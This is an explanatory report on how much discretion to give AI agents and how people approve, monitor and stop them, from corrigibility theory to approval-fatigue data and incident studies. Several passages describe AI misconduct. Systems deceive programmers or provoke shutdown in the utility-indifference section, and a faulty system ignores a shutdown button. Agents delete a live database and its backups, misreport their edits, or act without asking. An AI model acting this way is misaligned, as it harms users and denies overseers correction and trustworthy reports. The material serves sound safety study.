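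Firmer rules would have helped in at least one category. No task that day required private information, so a "never" rule there would have blocked two overreaching actions without blocking any required ones. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, and they could not have known in advance that no task would need private information. Spending, sending and deleting each included both required and overreaching actions. "Never spend money" would have stopped both the lounge pass and the taxi to the airport. Participants who answered "ask" may have understood that the categories were too broad.

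Even a firm rule needs software that can enforce it. Yan built a program in which an AI model reads each tool's description and assigns the tool to categories, so that a rule such as "never delete anything" can block the right tools. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its labels for what each tool does exactly matched human reviewers' labels 69 per cent of the time. In a simulated test of "never" rules, it failed to block 14 per cent of forbidden tools and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

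Yan suggests that an agent could instead propose narrower rules based on what its user does. If she has approved five messages to her sister, it might offer to stop asking about messages to her sister but keep asking about messages to strangers. She then wouldn't have to foresee every case, as long as her past approvals reflect what she wants. In 24 cases, people approved things they had said they would never allow, which is a reason to check whether a user's approvals reflect what she wants before turning a habit into a rule.

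## How much discretion to give

A principal leaves a decision to a system because she expects a worse result if she makes it herself. The system may have information she lacks, act sooner than she could, or handle more cases than she has time for. But its objective may differ from hers, or its estimate of what she wants may be wrong. How much discretion to give depends on how these risks compare with the gains.

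### What a Mars rover decides

Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. If an engineer saw a rock in a rover's path and told the rover to stop, the command would arrive at least 25 minutes after the rover took the picture. The delay makes it impossible to steer the rovers in real time, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates them.

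Planners on Earth study images and slope data, then send the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover drives between them in one of several modes that give it different amounts of discretion. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance it had driven in each mode by December 2025.

| What the rover does | Total distance | Longest distance in one Martian day |
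|---|---|---|
| Follows the path sent from Earth | 9.9 km | 93 m |
| Checks the ground and stops at an obstacle | 0.3 km | 39 m |
| Finds its own way round obstacles | 31.9 km | 403 m |

In the last mode, the rover chooses its own path to a goal, but it must still stay out of "keep-out zones" that the planners have drawn on its map.

The rover covers about 93 metres an hour when it finds its own way, only slightly more than the 82 or so it covers when following a path from Earth. It saves far more time by not waiting for people to look at new pictures. If it had to ask Earth before every ten metres of a half-kilometre boulder field, the signals alone would take almost 21 hours. In 2023 Perseverance crossed a field of that size, and JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* estimates that it needed about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have taken.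 Gizmodo's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Sets New Speed Records on Mars* (2023) puts the saving at about 12 Martian days compared with Curiosity, an older rover.

How autonomous Perseverance is depends on what is counted as autonomous driving. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover made about 90 per cent of its journey autonomously, against 6.2 per cent for Curiosity. Maimone and colleagues also write "over 90%", but their table shows only 75 per cent of the distance driven in the mode in which the rover finds its own way. The higher figure probably includes stretches where the software assessed the ground without choosing the path. An earlier paper by the mission's engineers, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, counts this way, reporting that the navigation software "evaluated" 88 per cent of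 the first 17.7 kilometres.

Perseverance overtook Curiosity's total distance in about a third of the time, but not all of that progress came from its autonomy. Maimone and colleagues partly credit the mission's strategy of driving a long way between sampling sites.

Sometimes the people on Earth have information that the rover lacks. In late 2024 it reached a 75-metre stretch of nearly featureless ground. Its software measures movement by tracking visible details, so it kept failing there and cut short two drives. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could free itself even if its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

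In December 2025 JPL gave part of the planners' job to an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, which chose the waypoints for two drives of 210 and 246 metres. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Engineers have time for such a check when a route is planned in advance, but a rover avoiding a rock can't wait for one.

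The Perseverance rover has no objective that competes with its planners', so to decide how much discretion to give it, they only have to judge how well it drives. The decision is harder when a system has better information than its principal but would use it to pursue a slightly different goal.

### An informed agent with a bias

Economists call this the **delegation problem**, and Bengt Holmström set out the classic version in 1977. Suppose a hotel manager uses an AI agent to decide what share of the bill to refund to each guest who complains. Let s be the right share, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows s from reading the complaint, but the manager doesn't know s because she has no time to read complaints.

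The agent's training rewarded it for pleasing guests, so it prefers to refund s + b, where b is its bias. It can go above the whole bill by adding vouchers. If it refunds y, the manager's loss is the squared error:

loss = (y − s)²

She could order the agent to refund half of every bill. This ignores all of the agent's information, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she gives it full discretion, every refund is too large by b and her loss is b².

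She could also let the agent choose any refund up to a cap of 1 − b. The agent then gets its way whenever s + b is below the cap, which happens in a fraction 1 − 2b of cases, and each of those costs her b². In the rest it refunds exactly 1 − b. The right share in those cases lies between 1 − 2b and 1, so the error ranges evenly from b too much to b too little, which adds 2b³/3. Her average loss is:

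(1 − 2b)·b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

This holds for b up to 1/2. When the cap applies, the manager knows only that s is between 1 − 2b and 1. The cap is the best one available because it equals the midpoint of that range, 1 − b, which is the refund she would choose herself with only that information.

| Bias b | Fixed order | Full discretion | Capped discretion | Cases in which the agent chooses freely |
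|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0% |

With a bias of 0.2, full discretion is much better than a fixed order. With a bias of 0.4, full discretion is nearly twice as bad as a fixed order, but capped discretion is still slightly better. An agent with a substantial bias can therefore be worth using if the manager limits its choices where its bias would do the most harm. The cap falls as the bias grows, and at a bias of 1/2 the agent has no useful discretion left.

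*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) reviews later work that tested how far the result depends on these assumptions. Holmström had proved that a single range of permitted decisions is best in a case like the hotel's. In 1991 Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano let the bias change with s and found that a range is still best unless the bias is very sensitive to s, in which case the principal should offer just two options. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) characterises the best set of permitted decisions much more generally and shows that a single range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

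### What the delegation model assumes

The manager has to know the agent's bias to set the cap. Suppose she thinks it is 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8, but it is really 0.4. Her average loss is then 0.088, which is worse than with a fixed order. If she makes the opposite mistake and caps an agent with a bias of 0.2 at 0.6, she loses 0.040, the same as with no cap. AI agents may not have a steady bias. An agent that handles most complaints perfectly but occasionally games its instructions doesn't fit the model, and its errors may all fall below the cap.

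The cap must also be enforceable, which is easy for a refund limit but much harder for a limit on how rude the agent may be to guests.

The model also assumes that the manager delegates the choice of a single number. Kleiner, in *Optimal delegation*, notes that most of the literature does the same. But an agent that clears an inbox makes many kinds of decision, and they don't all fit on one scale from too little to too much. Extending the model to repeated delegation is easier. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, studied a principal who deals with one agent after another indefinitely, and found that a threshold is still best when the bias is small.

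The last assumption is that the agent already knows s. Ball and Gao ask what happens if it must first work to find out. An agent with a bias of 0.1 that hasn't read the complaint prefers a refund of 0.6, since the average right share is 0.5. When the bias is small enough, the best rule caps refunds and also forbids those near the one the agent would choose without reading the complaint. An agent that skips the reading must then settle for a refund it likes less, which gives it a reason to read. Under some conditions, the principal even prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none, because the refund the biased agent would choose uninformed differs from the one she would choose, so forbidding it hurts her less. This applies to software only if an agent gains something by skipping the research, for example because its developer has trained it to save computing time.

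### When to wait for a person

The manager sets her agent's limits in advance. A system can also propose an action and wait for a person to decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when it has a reason to do so. In their game, a robot is considering an action and has three options:

1. Act at once and bypass the person.
2. Propose the action and wait. The person either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.
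3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's objective is whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure whether the action is good for her. Suppose an agent that buys stock for a shop could switch to a cheaper supplier. It estimates a probability of 0.7 that the switch is worth +10 to the owner and 0.3 that it is worth −20, perhaps because she knows of problems with that supplier. If it acts at once, the expected value is:

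0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the agent asks an owner who never makes mistakes, she approves only the good switches, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. This is 6 more than if the agent acts alone, because she prevents every bad switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad for her.

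Her decision is useful because it gives the agent information about what she wants. If lightning switched the agent off half the time, or a person decided by tossing a coin, the expected value of waiting would be 0.5, which is less than the value of acting at once.

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the switch is good or bad. The value of asking becomes:

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

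Any loss from asking is subtracted from this. If asking causes no loss, it is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than about 46 per cent of the time. If the delay causes a loss of 4, she has to be wrong less than about 15 per cent of the time for asking to be better.

The agent's confidence matters even more. The next table keeps the same gain and loss, assumes that asking has no downside, and varies only the probability that the switch is good.

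| Probability that the switch is good | Act at once | Ask a faultless owner | Error rate below which asking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An owner who is wrong one time in ten is well worth asking when the agent is 70 per cent confident, but not when it is 95 per cent confident. This rule is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is very likely to choose badly.

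The fixed error rate is a simplification. In the original paper's model, people err mostly when little is at stake. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), allows for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system produces less value when it is too unsure of what people want, since it often can't tell which action to propose. In their simulations, the loss was greater when the system had more actions to choose from. A designer who makes a system less sure so that it will defer more therefore risks making it less useful. They conclude that a system's uncertainty should match the evidence it has.

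The game also covers only one decision, in which the person is the only source of information about her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself. This is a serious gap for an agent that can read its user's old emails, because the more it can find out without her, the less reason it has to wait for her answer.

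### When to disobey an order

People also make mistakes when they give orders, so a system might serve them better by working out what they want and sometimes disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this choice. A person gives a robot a series of orders. She knows her preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't suit them, though the worse a mistake would be, the less likely she is to make it. The robot doesn't know her preferences and learns about them from her orders.

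Milli and colleagues measure two things. **Obedience** is the probability that the robot follows an order. The **autonomy advantage** is the extra value that its action brings, on average, compared with following the order:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot with a correct model of the person can provably do at least as well in every round as one that always obeys, and it does better overall unless she never gives a bad order. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its advantage over the obedient robot eventually becomes, but it takes longer to reach that advantage because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

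Suppose a woman has an AI agent book her flights. She has chosen cheap morning flights many times, then orders an expensive one that leaves at midnight. The agent might infer that she clicked on the wrong flight and book a morning one instead. If she did click on the wrong flight, the change helps her. But she may have chosen the midnight flight because her sister will be on it, and an agent that considers only prices and times cannot represent that reason.

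A wrong model of this kind can make the advantage negative. Suppose ten out of 100 bookings are slips, and the agent corrects them all, saving her £100 each time. If it also overrides 15 orders that she had good reasons for, and each override costs her £100, she ends up £500 worse off than if it had followed every order.

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model either left out features the person cared about or included irrelevant ones. With missing features, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. With irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but it eventually reached the maximum advantage over a robot that always obeyed. They recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

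How the robot estimates preferences also matters. If it picks the preferences that make the person's past orders most probable, it will obey the first order as long as some possible set of preferences would make that order the best choice. Its actions also won't change if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. The method that would be best with a perfect model doesn't guarantee either of these behaviors.

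Milli and colleagues turn the first property into a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. During this period, it checks whether its model can explain each order as if that order were the first. If the model often fails, it is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

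Their robot can only obey or disobey, but the flight agent could also ask, "Did you mean the midnight flight?" This would take the woman a few seconds and avoid both kinds of mistake. The model also measures the value of an action but not whether the robot had the authority to take it. Booking a different flight from the one she ordered is overreach, even if she later prefers it. Milli and colleagues hope that robots will eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but want them to err on the side of obedience for now.

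### A system that is confident and wrong

Suppose a software fault makes the shop's purchasing agent certain that the new supplier is worth +10. It then expects 10 from acting at once and 10 − 10e from asking, so any chance of human error would stop it from asking. The true value of acting is still 1, and the value of asking a faultless owner is still 7. The agent may therefore fail to consult the owner when its model is wrong, which is when she is most needed.

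*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection with a small game. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is. In Carey's game, a safe action gains 1, and a risky action either gains 2 or loses 50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. The system works properly 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, a sign error in its reward function makes the loss of 50 look like a gain of 54.

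The faulty system always prefers the risky action, whatever the person orders. It loses 50 in 5 per cent of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. No outcome in the game yields more than 2, so no set of orders gives the person a positive expected result. A shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it.

The result improves if engineers hard-code the system to stop when told. The person can then order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. She gains 1 when it works properly and nothing when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which the shutdown command works, it will, and the expected result is negative again. Offering the system a large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly.

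Carey chose these numbers to prove a point, and they don't indicate how often real systems have such faults. But the example does show that a hard-coded stop relies on one small piece of software that engineers can verify, while deference through uncertainty relies on the system's whole model of what people value. Carey adds that a safeguard against some modelling errors leaves the system unresponsive to correction when it has other errors, which limits what a test like Milli and colleagues' can achieve.

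*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws the boundary in a similar place. An agent that treats its goal as settled has a reason to see human intervention as mere interference. It no longer has that reason if it has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly sees people as the source of information about it.

### Corrigibility

Two years before Carey, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had asked how to build a system that accepts correction even when its designers have made a mistake. They call a system **corrigible** if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must:

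- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report them;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates.

They had already considered and rejected relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers build a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. If the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, it would probably resist, because it is uncertain about how to satisfy people but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

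Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the off switch. A system that gains by deceiving people would still have a reason to look for a form of deception the penalty doesn't cover. They instead want a system that has no such incentive.

To make the problem precise, they study a system with a shutdown button. The system should pursue its normal task until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and any systems it creates should also obey shutdown commands.

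An obvious approach is to reward the system for shutting down, but the size of the reward is critical. Suppose finishing the task gives the system 10 units of utility, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The system could make sure they don't by deceiving them, but would lose 1 unit of utility by doing so.

- With a shutdown reward of 2, honesty is worth 6 on average and deception is worth 9, so it deceives them.
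- With a reward of 20, it expects 15 if it behaves normally and 20 if it can get them to press the button. It might do something alarming to make them press it.
- With a reward of 10, it gains nothing either way and simply does its job.

A real system's prospects keep changing, so no fixed reward would stay right for long. **Utility indifference**, which Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced, adjusts the reward automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U_N is the value of the normal task, U_S is the value of shutting down properly, and a is the system's action before anyone decides about the button. If someone presses it, the system receives U_S plus a correction:

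f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses]

The system's expected value is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it shuts down when told and won't sacrifice any value to change the chance of a press, but they find two serious faults.

Because the system is always compensated, it won't give up anything to keep the shutdown button working either. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop on command would take even slightly more effort, it won't do so, however dangerous it would be for them to keep going after a shutdown.

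The system also has a reason to arrange for its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the system only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the only outcome without a press is heads, so the correction ensures it gets 10 either way. More realistically, a system that can't reach its own button might threaten to do something destructive after a disappointment so that people shut it down.

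Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open, and researchers have since tried other approaches. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such a system would avoid some dangerous incentives, and they respond to the worry that it would manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button. The philosopher Elliott Thornley treats the shutdown problem as an engineering problem that decision theorists could help to solve. *The Veto Variable* also discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training might make corrigibility a stable trait.

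This theory mostly concerns agents that maximise an explicit utility function, and nobody has written one down for today's language-model agents. Soares and colleagues expected the eventual framework to look nothing like theirs. But their building-site problem also arises for an ordinary AI agent that can start other programs. If a user switches off the agent, those programs may keep running unless somebody designed them to stop too.

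It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into making sure that the programs it starts will stop. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent required to ensure this with no limit on effort may waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. An engineer can instead have separate software start and stop every program for the agent. This works only if the agent has no other way to start a program, such as renting a server elsewhere.

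## Approving, monitoring and stopping

A system that accepts correction still needs somebody to notice its mistakes and respond in time. A person can **approve** or refuse an action before the system takes it, **monitor** the system during a run, and **stop** the work or **undo** its effects once something has gone wrong.

### What each kind of oversight demands

Suppose an AI agent tidying a company's customer database decides to delete 4,000 records that look like duplicates but belong to different customers who share a name.

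An approver has to predict what the deletion will do before she can know to refuse it. The request may show her only a line of code, from which she can't tell that the records belong to different people. The agent waits for her answer, so she has time to find out, but checking delays the work.

Someone who monitors the run has less time. She can prevent the harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to work < time until the harm is done

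If she checks the log every ten minutes, a mistake that begins at a random moment will run for five minutes on average before she looks. She then has to spot it among entries that mostly describe ordinary progress.

To stop the agent, she needs to know what is running and how to halt it. She can undo the deletion days later if a copy still exists and she knows where it is and which records were deleted.

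| Oversight | How fast the person must be | What remains at agent level 4 | What remains at agent level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent waits for her | Blockers and consequential actions | Nothing |
| Monitoring | Faster than the harm | She can see the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for comments | Activity logs |
| Stopping | Faster than the harm | She can refuse a request; other controls depend on the product | An emergency off-switch for everything |
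| Undoing | Before the old version disappears | Depends on the action | Depends on the action |

Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4 and which monitoring tools would show a level-5 user when to use the off-switch.

Some actions happen too fast for a person monitoring them to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Only approval could have prevented this, and even a careful approver might have missed the danger. The agent was doing a routine job on a test system, and nothing about the job showed that its access token, meant for managing web domains, also let it delete live data.

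### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

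Operators who rarely control a plant get out of practice, yet they have to take over when conditions are unusual and require more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

Watching is difficult because, as Bainbridge wrote, even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She drew on research into vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Some plants made operators keep a written log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people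 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also doubted that an operator could check a computer's decisions. If the computer does the job because it is faster or can take more into account, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, although the designers have decided that human judgement isn't good enough for the job. This is a serious problem when a level-5 agent handles material too complex for its users, who would also struggle to tell from a log that the agent had gone wrong.

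Bainbridge wrote about trained operators, but Wang and colleagues see the same pattern among ordinary users. One of their cases is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes before the car drove under a lorry crossing the road. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He was required to supervise the system, but after months of good performance he probably believed that he didn't need to.

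### A thousand approvals

Approving requests avoids the problem of watching a screen where nothing happens, because each request needs a response. But if an agent makes 1,000 requests and its user spends 30 seconds on each, reviewing them takes eight hours and 20 minutes.

Suppose a user reviews 1,000 actions, ten of which are bad. If she catches 90 per cent of the bad ones, one gets through, but if she grows tired and catches only 50 per cent, five get through. She may not notice the change, since "yes" is the right answer for the other 990. Approving everything without reading it would save her a day's work, and she would still be right 99 per cent of the time.

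Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop reading closely what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that they aren't reading the requests, because careful users would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude asks them to approve, perhaps because plans come up less often and users read them more closely, or because they find more in a plan to disagree with.

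Anthropic also gathered more direct evidence in an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, between eight and nine of the ten bad actions in the example would get through.

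Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The decline fits the research on vigilance, but even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so regular breaks would not have solved the problem. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer who looks after her employer's live systems might take more care.

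The experiment also promoted an Anthropic product, **auto mode**, in which a classifier (software that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent. However, a classifier that blocked every command would score 100 per cent, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands this one would have blocked in the test.

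Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, so for many users a classifier now usually approves actions in place of a person. The user starts getting approval requests again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### From approving to interrupting

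Users had begun to give up manual approval before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted more. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that the experienced users had moved from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in, and hadn't abandoned oversight.

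This is a reasonable explanation, though the figures don't show that monitoring worked. Users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, and nobody knows whether those were the ones that needed attention. Claude classified the reasons for interrupting. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

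The comparison may also reflect who stays as much as what people learn. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to work this way from the start. They were also mostly programmers, who can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the change to be slower or different in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

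Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before shortening somewhat. Watching a 45-minute turn from start to finish would exceed Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention.

People were also less involved in harder work. In a separate analysis of customers who build their own agents on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. A tool call is a single action an agent takes through its tools. Both figures are upper limits, because the classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

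Claude Code's questions partly make up for this. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overreached less often, but the result could not show that asking was the cause.

### Asking too rarely and too often

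An agent can fail its user by doing something serious without asking first, or by asking about things it should simply do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked for both kinds of failure in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about programming or running AI models. An AI model picked out 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't wanted. Some posts described several failures, for a total of 6,623.

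Of those 6,623 reported failures, 276 (4.2 per cent) concerned an agent that took a consequential action without asking, and 81 (1.2 per cent) concerned one that asked unnecessarily. The share of all tasks in which agents fail to ask is unknown, because the posts don't show how many tasks went well. People may also be more likely to write about a deleted folder than about a needless question.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the number of Reddit reports of each kind of failure did not correlate with how many participants had encountered it. Participants rated the severity of unnecessary questions at only 1.93 out of 5, and considered failing to ask more serious and harder to notice. Across all 23 kinds of failure, participants tended to expect to miss the ones they rated as more severe. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind, so the ranking of any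 single one is rough.

Users notice a needless question at once but may never learn about one the agent should have asked. A developer who relies on their immediate reactions could therefore easily make an agent ask too little.

The most common complaint, at 15.4 per cent, was about agents that kept running without making progress. Requiring approval does little to prevent this, since each step may be harmless, but someone who checks on the agent from time to time can stop it. Another 10.3 per cent of complaints were about agents that reported their work inaccurately. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. Someone who monitors an agent only by reading its summary will miss this kind of error. One survey participant now always reads the record of changed lines instead.

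### When every car asks at once

Even attentive staff can fall behind, as Waymo's did when a power cut stalled its taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Nearly a third of the city lost power. The taxis can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

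Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But a burst of requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo mainly blames the scale of the power cut for the gridlock.

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or staff, but an invented example shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and every car gets a prompt reply. During a power cut, 60 arrive each minute and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 15 minutes to reach a member of staff.

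The order in which remote staff answer the cars matters too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car doesn't help until the car in front has moved, so staff may need to free particular cars first. This is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

Waymo responded by reducing the number of questions. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This makes sense when hundreds of questions have the same cause, since one fact can answer many of them. It also removes a human check at some junctions, although the value of that check depends on the person giving the right answer. In the case of the school bus in Austin three weeks later, the person did not give the right answer.

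### How failures change with autonomy

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied whether agents fail differently when they do more on their own. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for agent products, the databases' "agentic" label, and titles containing the word "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its news reports and kept the 695 in which a real agent had failed in its dealings with people.

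Their definition of an agent is broad and includes chatbots and voice assistants. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, where the user took part in each of the system's actions. The other 242 were high autonomy, where the system took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. They then sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, which they derived from the cases, and an incident could count under more than one.

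| Failure | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know it is an AI, or in what role it is acting | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
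| Boundary violation | It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | They see the problem too late to prevent it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | They try to stop it or take over, and can't | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | They can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Behavioural drift | It gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
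| Overextended authority | It uses an old permission for a new purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | They rely on it too much for support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

All 12 occurred at both levels. At low autonomy, people often lost control of a conversation or a single device. For example, a German man's Alexa speaker started playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and it stopped only when the police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker. At high autonomy, the agent was often partway through a longer job and had already changed files, accounts or other people's arrangements by the time anyone objected.

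Repair changed in a similar way. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but the fix lasted only three days. The damage was still a false statement, which the company could in principle correct. When Google's Antigravity agent tried to clear one project's temporary files, it deleted everything on a section of the user's drive with a command that skips the recycle bin. Attempts at recovery largely failed.

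The sharpest contrast in the table is in timely intervention, where 54 of the 60 cases involved high autonomy. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the counts as rates, because news reports favour dramatic cases and most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent. When they checked 280 of the records they had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that their search missed about 230 incidents overall. All 23, however, fit the existing categories.

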